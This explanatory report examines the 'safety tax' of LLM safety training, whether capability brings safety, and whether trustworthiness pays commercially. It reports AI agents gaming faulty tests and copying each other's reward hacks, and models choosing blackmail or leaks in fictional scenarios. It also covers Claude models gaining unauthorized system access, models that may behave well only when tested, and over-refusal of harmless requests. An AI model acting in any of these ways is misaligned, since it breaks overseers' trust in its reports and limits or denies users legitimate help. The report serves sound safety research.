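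*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model using a copy of itself. The model being trained, called the student, answers a request. The copy, called the teacher, has fixed weights and gets an extra instruction to refuse if the request is harmful or to help if it is not. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token toward the teacher's. Fu's team found that the two differed most in the first ten tokens, where a model starts either to comply or to refuse, so most of the correction happens there. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate every word of a prepared answer.

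The table compares each new method with the safety training that its developers used as a comparison. All scores are percentages.

| New method | Model and test | Before | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space constraint | Llama3-8B, grade-school math | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B, following precise instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B, academic knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
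| Self-distillation | Qwen3-0.6B, five reasoning tests | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Self-distillation | Qwen3-8B, five reasoning tests | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

The new methods usually preserve more capability, though not on every test. Gradient projection almost eliminated the loss in instruction following but doubled the small loss in academic knowledge. On Llama3.1-8B, it recovered only about 60 percent of the lost instruction following and reduced safety somewhat. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score above its starting point because the model improved on two programming tests, although its math and science scores fell slightly.

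As a control, Niu's team also trained Llama3-8B on people's rankings of helpfulness instead of on safety labels. Its math score fell even further, to 60.0, and it answered harmful requests much more often. So further training on a narrow set of examples can damage a skill whatever the examples are meant to teach, and at least part of the so-called safety tax comes from careless retraining.

Protecting general skills can lengthen training. In one test by Sun's team, ordinary fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes, gradient projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and replay with general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Niu's constraint added less than 10 percent to the time for each training step. Someone also has to check each new model for lost skills that the chosen tests might miss.

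### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of math and coding cannot detect over-refusal, because their problems contain nothing that would trigger a refusal. Fu and colleagues therefore also tested five models on harmless requests. No model refused more than 0.5 percent of them before safety training, but the models refused between 8 and 27 percent after training with the comparison method. Self-distillation lowered that rate for four of the five models.

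Qwen3-1.7B was the exception. Self-distillation raised its average on the reasoning tests from 71.4 to 72.0, so by the usual definition its tax was negative. But the model went from refusing none of the harmless requests to refusing 21 percent of them, so a user would probably have found it much less capable.

Over-refusal also hurts the user, who doesn't get help with a harmless request, while refusing to help with an attack protects third parties. A company that wants to please its customers therefore has a reason to loosen refusals, even if the model then complies with more harmful requests.

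Extra refusals do not always make a model hard to misuse, either. Fu's team also tested the models against an automated attacker that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. Self-distillation protected three of the five models against it less well than the comparison method did.

### Adding safety to pretraining

Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much about AI behaving badly. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added invented documents in which AI systems face a temptation and act as people intend. These documents made up about 1 percent of the data. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers'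 goals or to the model's own.

The share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the team had written no documents. The difference lasted through later training. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

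The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when the team added the documents throughout pretraining, and to 47 percent when it added them only near the end. With documents throughout, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55 percent, while instruction following did not change. Each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Adding the documents late still gave most of the safety benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing model without starting again.

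Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, so safety may have improved less than the fall in bad choices suggests.

### Young's geometric account

Several of these methods improve safety by avoiding directions that matter for other skills. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical account of how much they can improve safety under that restriction. Each layer of a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in certain other directions makes the model better at particular tasks. Together, the task directions span a capability subspace, much as two crossing lines on a table span the tabletop.

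Give the safety direction, v, a length of 1 and project it onto the capability subspace, as a lamp overhead casts a pencil's shadow on the table. The tax rate is the squared length of the shadow:

τ = ‖P v‖²,

where P stands for the projection. With only one capability, τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is zero at 90 degrees, about 3 percent at 80 degrees and 50 percent at 45 degrees.

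The tax rate τ measures how much the safety and capability directions overlap, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that the model loses half its ability. For a change of fixed size, training that must leave capability unchanged can achieve √(1 − τ) of the safety gain possible without that requirement. That is 98 percent when the directions are 80 degrees apart and 71 percent when they are 45 degrees apart. Similarly, the training step (3, 4) described above has an overlap of (3/5)², or 36 percent, with the first axis, and removing its component along that axis leaves √0.64, or 80 percent, of its length.

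Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the rate doesn't show whether the overlap helps or hurts. Young describes a rate of 100 percent as a case in which any gain in safety reduces capability. By Young's equation, that is true when the directions are opposite (180 degrees), but the rate is also 100 percent when they are the same (0 degrees), and then safety and capability rise together. Predicting a loss therefore also requires knowing the sign of the cosine.

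Young distinguishes two sources of overlap. The first is that a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts overlap slightly. If these directions are random, 40 unrelated capabilities add an average of 1 percent to the tax rate in a model with 4,000 dimensions, and 0.25 percent in one with 16,000. The second source is the tasks themselves, and a larger model would not remove this overlap. Persuading and manipulating a reader both require a good idea of what the reader believes, and knowledge of chemistry helps with both medicines and poisons.

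The account depends on the strong assumptions that the model represents safety and capability as straight directions and that training changes the model only a little. The results describe average behavior, not the worst case that an attacker looks for. Young also takes the safety direction as given, though finding one that captures what people mean by safety may be the harder problem. The theory makes a testable prediction that angles measured before safety training will show which skills will get worse, but Young reports no experiment that tests it.

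### The case for a negative alignment tax

Some people in AI safety hope for techniques that make a model both safer and more capable. Competing companies would adopt such techniques out of self-interest, and nobody would have to persuade them to slow down. Advocates offer RLHF as an early example. It made models less likely to produce toxic answers, and the leading companies all adopted it because it also improved their products.

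Critics reply that RLHF combines training in helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the gain comes from the helpfulness training. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on a test of usefulness, 70 after helpfulness training, and 67 after training in both helpfulness and harmlessness. The safe model has a negative tax of 17 points relative to the pretrained model, but a positive tax of 3 relative to the model trained only for helpfulness. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to add harmlessness training.

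The early InstructGPT results are of the first kind. The studies by Niu, Sun and Fu are closer to the second, because they start with models that already work as assistants. In these studies, ordinary safety training usually lowered scores, but the test is imperfect because the starting models had already received some safety training. Niu's control also complicates the critics' case, because extra helpfulness training lowered the math score as well in that experiment.

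Models sometimes become slightly more capable after safety training. One of the older methods that Niu's team tested, BFPO, made Llama3-8B safer on five of seven safety tests and raised its math score from 75.4 to 78.3. But BFPO trains on general examples as well as safety examples, so the general ones may have caused the math gain.

Critics also argue that even if some safety techniques improve today's products, a safe version of a far more advanced system could still be harder to build than an unsafe one. The money a company spends on such a technique might also have bought a larger gain in capability elsewhere. So even a real negative tax would not by itself make slowing unnecessary, and more test scores cannot answer this objection.

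### When one ethical goal harms another

The goals of responsible AI can also conflict with each other. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concludes that training techniques for one dimension of responsible AI consistently made others worse.

In one study, researchers trained models to classify images of faces and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To protect privacy, they added random noise during training so that nobody could work out whose pictures the models had learned from. The noise made the models less fair and less explainable, and lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. In another study, hospitals trained a shared model to recognize Alzheimer's disease. Stronger privacy protection lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points and did the most harm at hospitals with little data.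 Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing.

Some of this evidence does not support the word "consistently." Training the face programs on altered copies of images made them more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. Stanford HAI also cites a comparison of 11 language models in which no model led on all three of robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic text. The comparison shows that the models had different strengths, but not that improving one quality would weaken another. Neither of the two training studies tested safety training of language models.

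The conflicts still matter for the claim that ethics and capability go together, because a company may find that one kind of ethics work improves its product and another makes it worse. The most profitable combination could leave out privacy or protection for third parties.

### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the recent experiments with safety training used models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Huang's team also trained one with 32 billion, which is still far smaller than the most advanced, or frontier, models. Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less capability. With Fu's comparison method, the average reasoning score fell by 7.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 3.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.7 points for Qwen3-8B. The early Anthropic results and the part of Young's theory about unrelated concepts are consistent with this.

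Other results do not fit this pattern. When Sun's team fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models for safety, the largest (7 billion parameters) lost the most instruction-following ability. It lost 7.0 points, while the smallest lost 5.4. The model that lost two-thirds of its reasoning accuracy also had 7 billion parameters. If Young is right about persuasion and chemistry, some conflicts between safety and capability will remain however large the model is.

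Small differences in scores, such as a gain or loss of one point, may also mean little, though a loss of 39 points is certainly real. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that when leading models score close together on a benchmark, the wording of the prompts or leaked test questions can matter as much as the gap between the models. They cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

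The results from small models are better evidence of why safety training reduces capability than of how much it does. They show that forgetting and unfamiliar examples can damage a model and that developers can reduce the damage. A frontier developer trains on much more data and can mix safety examples with general ones from the start, so its losses could be much smaller. It may also need to teach behavior that is harder than refusing, such as staying within its permissions during a task that lasts for days. To measure how much capability a frontier model loses, outside researchers would need both the released model and the version from before its safety training.

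## Do more capable models become safer by themselves?

The experiments in the previous section measured how safety training affects capability. Capability could also affect safety, with models becoming safer as they get better at ordinary tasks. A model that understands instructions well is less likely to delete the wrong files, but it can also write more convincing messages for a scammer. If gains in capability generally made models safer, slowing development would delay safer models.

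*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models that do well on ordinary benchmarks also do well on safety benchmarks. The models it covers are now more than two years old, so its figures are out of date, but other researchers have since used a similar method on newer models.

### How Ren's team measured capability

Ren's team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, math and reasoning. They arranged them in a grid, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

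To get one capability score per model, they used principal component analysis. This technique gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

capability scores = B × w.

The weights, w, make the models' totals differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. If there were only two benchmarks and their scores tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1.2 standard deviations above average in math and 0.8 above in reading would score 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or about 1.4.

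This single score captured 71 percent of the variation among the chat models, so a model that was good at one task was usually good at the others. The very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

The team then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, counting higher scores as safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

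ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100 percent when they are identical and −100 percent when one reverses the other. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers it from 100 to 80 percent.

A high correlation means a developer could probably raise the safety score just by building a more capable model. For comparison, the math sections of two US college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5 percent. A low correlation, which Ren's team defined as anything below 40 percent, means the score depends on something else, though it could also mean the benchmark measures nothing useful. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse on safety.

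### Which safety scores rose with capability

The correlations for chat models, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving preferred answers, as judged by a language model | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving preferred answers, as judged by users | 62.1 |
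| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not using stereotypes to guess an answer | −37.3 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −28.4 to −42.8 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −46.1 to −53.0 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8 |
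| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 |

More capable models were better at recognizing what is ethical, but they behaved worse in adventure games and flattered users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behavior may not. They advise researchers to measure each new benchmark's correlation with capability instead of assuming it.

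The companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, but this does not seem to fully explain the high correlations. Among base models, which have had only pretraining, the correlation was still 64 percent for MT-Bench and 70 percent for TruthfulQA. It was −66 percent for sycophancy, so training on human preferences cannot be the only cause of flattery.

With 26 models, a correlation between about −39 and 39 percent could easily be chance. All three bias results and two of the three jailbreak results fall in that range. The result for weapons knowledge is strong but close to automatic, because a model that knows more about biology in general will know more about dangerous biology. Developers can train such a model to refuse, but the result still explains how total risk could rise while most safety scores improve. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes,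 but a criminal who gets past its refusals can do more with it.

### How a gain in capability can pass for safety

Safetywashing means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was easy to do with around half of the safety benchmarks they studied, because scores on them were closely tied to capability. Companies may do it to look responsible, and researchers may do it to win grants. Sometimes people count work as safety research simply because a safety team did it.

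Calibration is a good example. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest version of the measure their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model scores much better only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

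The BBQ benchmark for bias has two versions. The ambiguous version leaves out the information needed to answer its questions, so a model that answers anyway is probably relying on a stereotype. The other version supplies that information and mostly tests reading comprehension. Scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. The benchmark's creators presented this version as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a measure of safety.

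### A dilemma for people who call responsibility a capability

Some people argue that responsibility is itself a capability, so a company that pursues capability will also get responsibility. The correlations create a dilemma for them. If an ethical property rises with capability, as avoiding misconceptions did, ordinary development already improves it and a separate ethics budget looks unnecessary. If the correlation is low or negative, as it was for sycophancy, more capability will not produce the property and somebody has to work on it separately. Ren and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to leave alone the problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will remain.

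A correlation between safety and capability shows whether more capable models rank higher on safety, not whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose three successive models, each more capable than the last, answer 30, 40 and 50 percent of medical questions safely. The rank correlation is 100 percent, but the best model still gives an unsafe answer half the time. Its developer has to do separate safety work or wait for a better model, and waiting delays the release.

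Comparing models also can't show what happens when a company does ethics work on one of them. The companies in the Gender Shades audit, for example, made their programs both fairer and more accurate. The dilemma therefore counts against the view that more capable models become ethical by themselves, but not against the technical claim that ethics work can improve a product.

### Results for newer models

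Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a partial update in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They measured the capability of about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 with two knowledge tests, and compared it with the models' success at customer service tasks and with two kinds of safety. In one safety test, models faced fictional situations in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. In the other, they received forbidden requests through three kinds of jailbreak. The researchers later repeated both safety tests with about 40 models. The table gives the correlations with capability in percent.

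| | About 20 models | About 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer service tasks | 60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −44 | −16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8 | 34 |

Capability predicted task performance much better than it predicted safe behavior. Both safety correlations rose when the team added models, which could mean that the relation is improving, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Among the team's first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognizing harmless behavior, with a correlation of −64 percent. That pattern disappeared with 18 models, when the correlation was 2 percent.

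The answer can also depend on which score is used. The benchmark R-Judge tests whether models can label records of AI agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its usual score, F1, combines precision and recall and had a 76 percent correlation with one of the knowledge tests. The share of harmless records that a model labeled safe had a correlation of only 16 percent with the same test. F1 is a poor measure here because a program that labels every record unsafe gets perfect recall and a precision of 52.7 percent, the share of records that are unsafe. That program's F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models.

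Who built the model mattered more than how capable it was. Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between developers even after adjusting for capability. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 percent. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), another safety benchmark, where higher scores are safer, Mistral Large scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 0.89. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 10 percent between models' safety and users' ratings of them.

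### Reasoning models at both ends of a ranking

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers sent each model harmful requests from five datasets, many of them disguised, and counted how often it gave an unsafe response. The three safest models were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers think reasoning helps because a model can reconsider a request before it answers.

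Capability seems to have improved safety here, but not in every model that had learned to reason. The family based on DeepSeek-R1 was among the three least safe. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, training smaller existing models on the answers of a larger one, and they were consistently less safe than before that training. Reasoning may help a model apply safety rules that its developer has taught it, but it doesn't supply the rules. The drop in safety also fits the finding by Huang's team, in the previous section, that training models to reason made them less safe.

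The smaller GPT-OSS model was safer than the larger one, and Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability and training mattered more to safety than size did. Newer models were not always safer either. Three from the second half of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which came out in July 2024.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

These studies all tested models one at a time, but a model may behave differently in a team. Companies now run teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

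Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. In a simplified example, the program should add two numbers, but one test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code fails that test, but an agent can cheat by writing code that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. Agents were instructed not to use such tricks, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which in most experiments showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. The table shows how often one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated.

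| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contained only honest work | 4% |
| The record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The same, after an honest agent posted a warning | 82% |
| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The model had the same weights in every case, so testing a single agent would have missed most of the problem. The cheat in the record gave agents a method that worked, which may explain why many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. Agents also seemed to treat acceptance as permission. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, agents copied it far more often if it was labeled "accepted". When lone agents saw no cheat but read one sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and did not see that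 sentence.

Warnings worked much better when given before a cheat had been accepted, with only 20 percent of agents going on to cheat. Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. OpenAI's agents seem to have copied each other in a similar way during a real security incident in 2026, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong the effect was.

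The experiments were narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Vaid also did not rank the models by capability, so the results cannot show whether more capable agents copy cheats more often. They do show that a model can be good enough to solve the problem and obey the rule almost every time on its own, yet still break it in a team.

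### Do capable models understand rules better?

People who expect more capable models to be safer can reply that many failures come from misunderstanding, and that capable models understand instructions and social norms better. The 82 percent correlation for ETHICS and one result from Vaid's experiments support this view. In those experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

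A Google DeepMind study offers evidence for both sides. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to redefine the symbols in a theorem so that it became trivially true. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes this way. About 24 percent of the agents objected, according to tbreak, compared with the 14 percent that cheated. The objectors checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating, and the platform still accepted the false proofs.

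An agent can understand a norm and still break it, and knowing what graders accept can even help it cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a related problem in its own models, three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, neither of which is a failure to understand instructions.

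Better scores are also harder to interpret once companies train models with those scores in mind. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. A model that can recognize a test could behave well during it and differently afterward, and more capable models are probably better at recognizing tests.

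### When risk is low because models are limited

The most direct evidence on catastrophic risk comes from a review of Anthropic's own assessment. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

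METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used similar reasoning, relying partly on the limited capabilities of an older model, Claude Opus 4.

If the risk from a model is low only because its capability is limited, the risk can rise as capability improves. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe and a 1 percent chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is 0.01 percent. If the next model is just as likely to try but has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.2 percent, or 20 times as high. Greater capability might also make the model less likely to try, for example by improving its understanding of what people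 want, but the chance of an attempt would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.05 percent to keep the risk where it was.

The developer may also get little warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might both change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

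## Does trustworthiness win customers and improve company results?

If models don't become safe just by becoming more capable, somebody has to pay for separate safety work. The commercial claim from the first section is that customers will, because fewer failures and visible safeguards make people trust a system, trust makes them use it more, and more use brings in revenue. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, and the evidence that reliability increases use is better than the evidence that responsibility increases revenue.

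Trustworthiness is how safe and reliable a system is, while trust is how safe and reliable people believe it is. Ethics work can win customers through trust only if they can tell a trustworthy system from an untrustworthy one.

### Do people avoid AI that they don't trust?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66 percent of people used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. So at least 20 percent used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Distrust didn't stop these people from using AI, though it may limit what they use it for.

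Companies seem to be more cautious, at least about AI agents. In 2025, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders outside China what kept them from using agents throughout their organizations. Security and risk concerns came first, at 62 percent, compared with 38 percent for technical limitations. A supplier that made its agents more secure would therefore remove the most common obstacle to selling more of them. Lack of trust can also rule out some purchases entirely. The consulting firm PwC describes an airline that limited generative AI to internal productivity tools and excluded any use that could affect the safety of passengers or employees.

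### An experiment with visible errors

Surveys cannot show that reliability causes use, because people who like AI may both trust it more and use it more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) therefore varied a tool's reliability experimentally. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, and randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors.

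Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and won 50 cents each time it drew the right diagram. For each task, a computer picked a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others kept their money. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance is worth. The middle column of the table shows that value, which is the 50-cent prize multiplied by the success rate that participants had seen.

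| Errors in ten attempts | Expected winnings | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

People paid more for a more reliable tool, but cutting the errors from five to one raised the expected winnings by 20 cents and the average bid by only about 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted they would get results as good as the examples. Others may have disliked gambling.

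The experiment also made errors unusually easy to notice. Participants could compare each diagram with the intended one, and afterward they saw a summary of the tool's error rate. Few customers get such a summary, so the reward for reliability could be even smaller in ordinary use. The errors harmed nobody else, so the experiment cannot show whether customers would pay to protect other people.

### Trust without trustworthiness

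In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 percent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent were making mistakes in their work because of AI. A developer that halves its error rate may gain little from customers who don't check its output, at least until an error causes them trouble.

Some systems may win trust through behavior that makes them less safe. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts like those people send to AI companions. The models tested encouraged attachment more often than they kept a distance. For example, they acted human or agreed with the user when they shouldn't have, instead of suggesting that the user talk to other people.

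In another study that Stanford HAI cites, Zhang and colleagues analyzed more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app. They found that some users went along with harmful behavior because they had come to trust or depend on the chatbot. In such cases trust increases use, as the commercial claim predicts, but the company earns money from a product that harms its customers.

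### Does trust make people pay?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined what people would pay for AI agents in different parts of their lives. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee, and each additional unit on the trust measure multiplied the odds by 1.52. Among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict how much they would pay.

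Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of 1,000 people would pay $5 a month, the odds are 1, and monthly revenue is $2,500. Multiplying the odds by 1.52 raises the share of payers to about 60 percent and revenue to about $3,015. The company gains about 103 customers at the same $5 price.

That calculation assumes that trust causes the willingness to pay, which a survey cannot establish. In addition, the question was about trust in AI generally. If one company's good conduct makes people trust all AI more, some of the new customers will go to its competitors.

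### Do companies that discuss responsible AI innovate more?

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether responsibility helps whole companies. Their sample covered members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 2011 to 2021, excluding financial companies and companies without patents. It had 2,670 observations, each covering one company in one year. They used a list of 480 terms and a language model to find mentions of responsible AI in 2,452 transcripts of calls where executives discuss results with investors. They then counted the patents each company applied for in the following year.

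The researchers recorded attention to responsible AI as yes or no, counting a single mention as yes, and used the logarithm of the number of patents. A coefficient of b therefore means that companies with a mention had about e^b times as many patents as similar companies without one. The table converts their main results into percentages.

| Estimate | Coefficient | Difference in patents |
|---|---|---|
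| Any mention of responsible AI | 0.671 | +96% |
| The same, after weighting the two groups to make them alike | 0.167 | +18% |
| The same, after modeling which companies mention it | 0.143 | +15% |
| Mentions of explainable AI | 1.107 | +203% |
| Mentions of fairness | −0.469 | −37% |

The weighting gives more influence to companies that don't mention responsible AI but resemble those that do, for instance in size and research spending. It removed most of the difference, so much of the 96 percent probably came from other differences between the two groups. Discussing explainable AI is also unlikely to triple a company's patents. More likely, companies that already do a lot of AI research have more reason to discuss explainable AI.

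The fairness result is statistically weak, but it is evidence against the idea that all ethics work helps innovation. Xiong and colleagues suggest that audits and reviews take engineers' time and make managers more cautious.

Two further results weaken the case that attention causes innovation. The researchers found no significant relation between how often companies mentioned responsible AI and how many patents they had, though there should be one if attention caused innovation. They also concluded that steady attention works better than short bursts, but they measured steadiness by the standard deviation of mentions over several years, which is higher when attention is less steady. The positive relation they found therefore seems to support the opposite conclusion.

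Xiong and colleagues looked into why attention to responsible AI might help. Companies that mentioned it went on to employ more AI specialists, and their research spending fluctuated less. Neither finding involves customers, and a company can file many patents without selling more. The relation was also much weaker in high-technology industries, which include the companies that develop advanced AI. The estimated difference there was about 15 percent, compared with 62 percent elsewhere.

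Executives' statements to investors may also differ from what their companies do. In *Doing versus Saying*, Bughin points to an important gap in knowledge about whether companies follow the AI governance rules they announce. Xiong and colleagues describe their results as associations that are consistent with a causal effect but do not prove one.

### What would show an effect on profits?

A better test would follow the same companies before and after they change how they govern AI. *Exploring the impact of responsible AI governance on corporate performance* (2025), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, does this with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change at companies that adopt a practice with the change at companies that do not.

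Suppose profit margins rise from 10 to 13 percent at companies that adopt responsible AI governance, and from 8 to 10 percent at the others. The adopters gained three points, but they might have gained two of those anyway, as the others did, so the estimated effect is one point. Comparing only the final margins would give three points, because the adopters were already two points more profitable.

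The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new governance. If the adopters also hired better managers that year, the estimated effect of governance would include the effect of better management. The journal published a corrigendum to the article (2025) in December, so anyone who relies on its estimates should use the corrected version.

### Surveys and simulations by companies that sell advice

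In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 30 percent of respondents said responsible AI policies had increased customer trust, and 28 percent said they had improved business outcomes such as revenue. Another 20 percent saw no significant effect. On speed, 19 percent said products reached the market faster, and 16 percent said they reached it more slowly.

Grabmeier, in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, describes a survey of US company officials by researchers including Dennis Hirsch of Ohio State University. The officials ranked better product quality as the largest benefit of managing AI responsibly, ahead of lower legal and regulatory risk. This fits the technical claim better than the idea that customers reward a good reputation. In both surveys, though, respondents were judging their own companies' policies.

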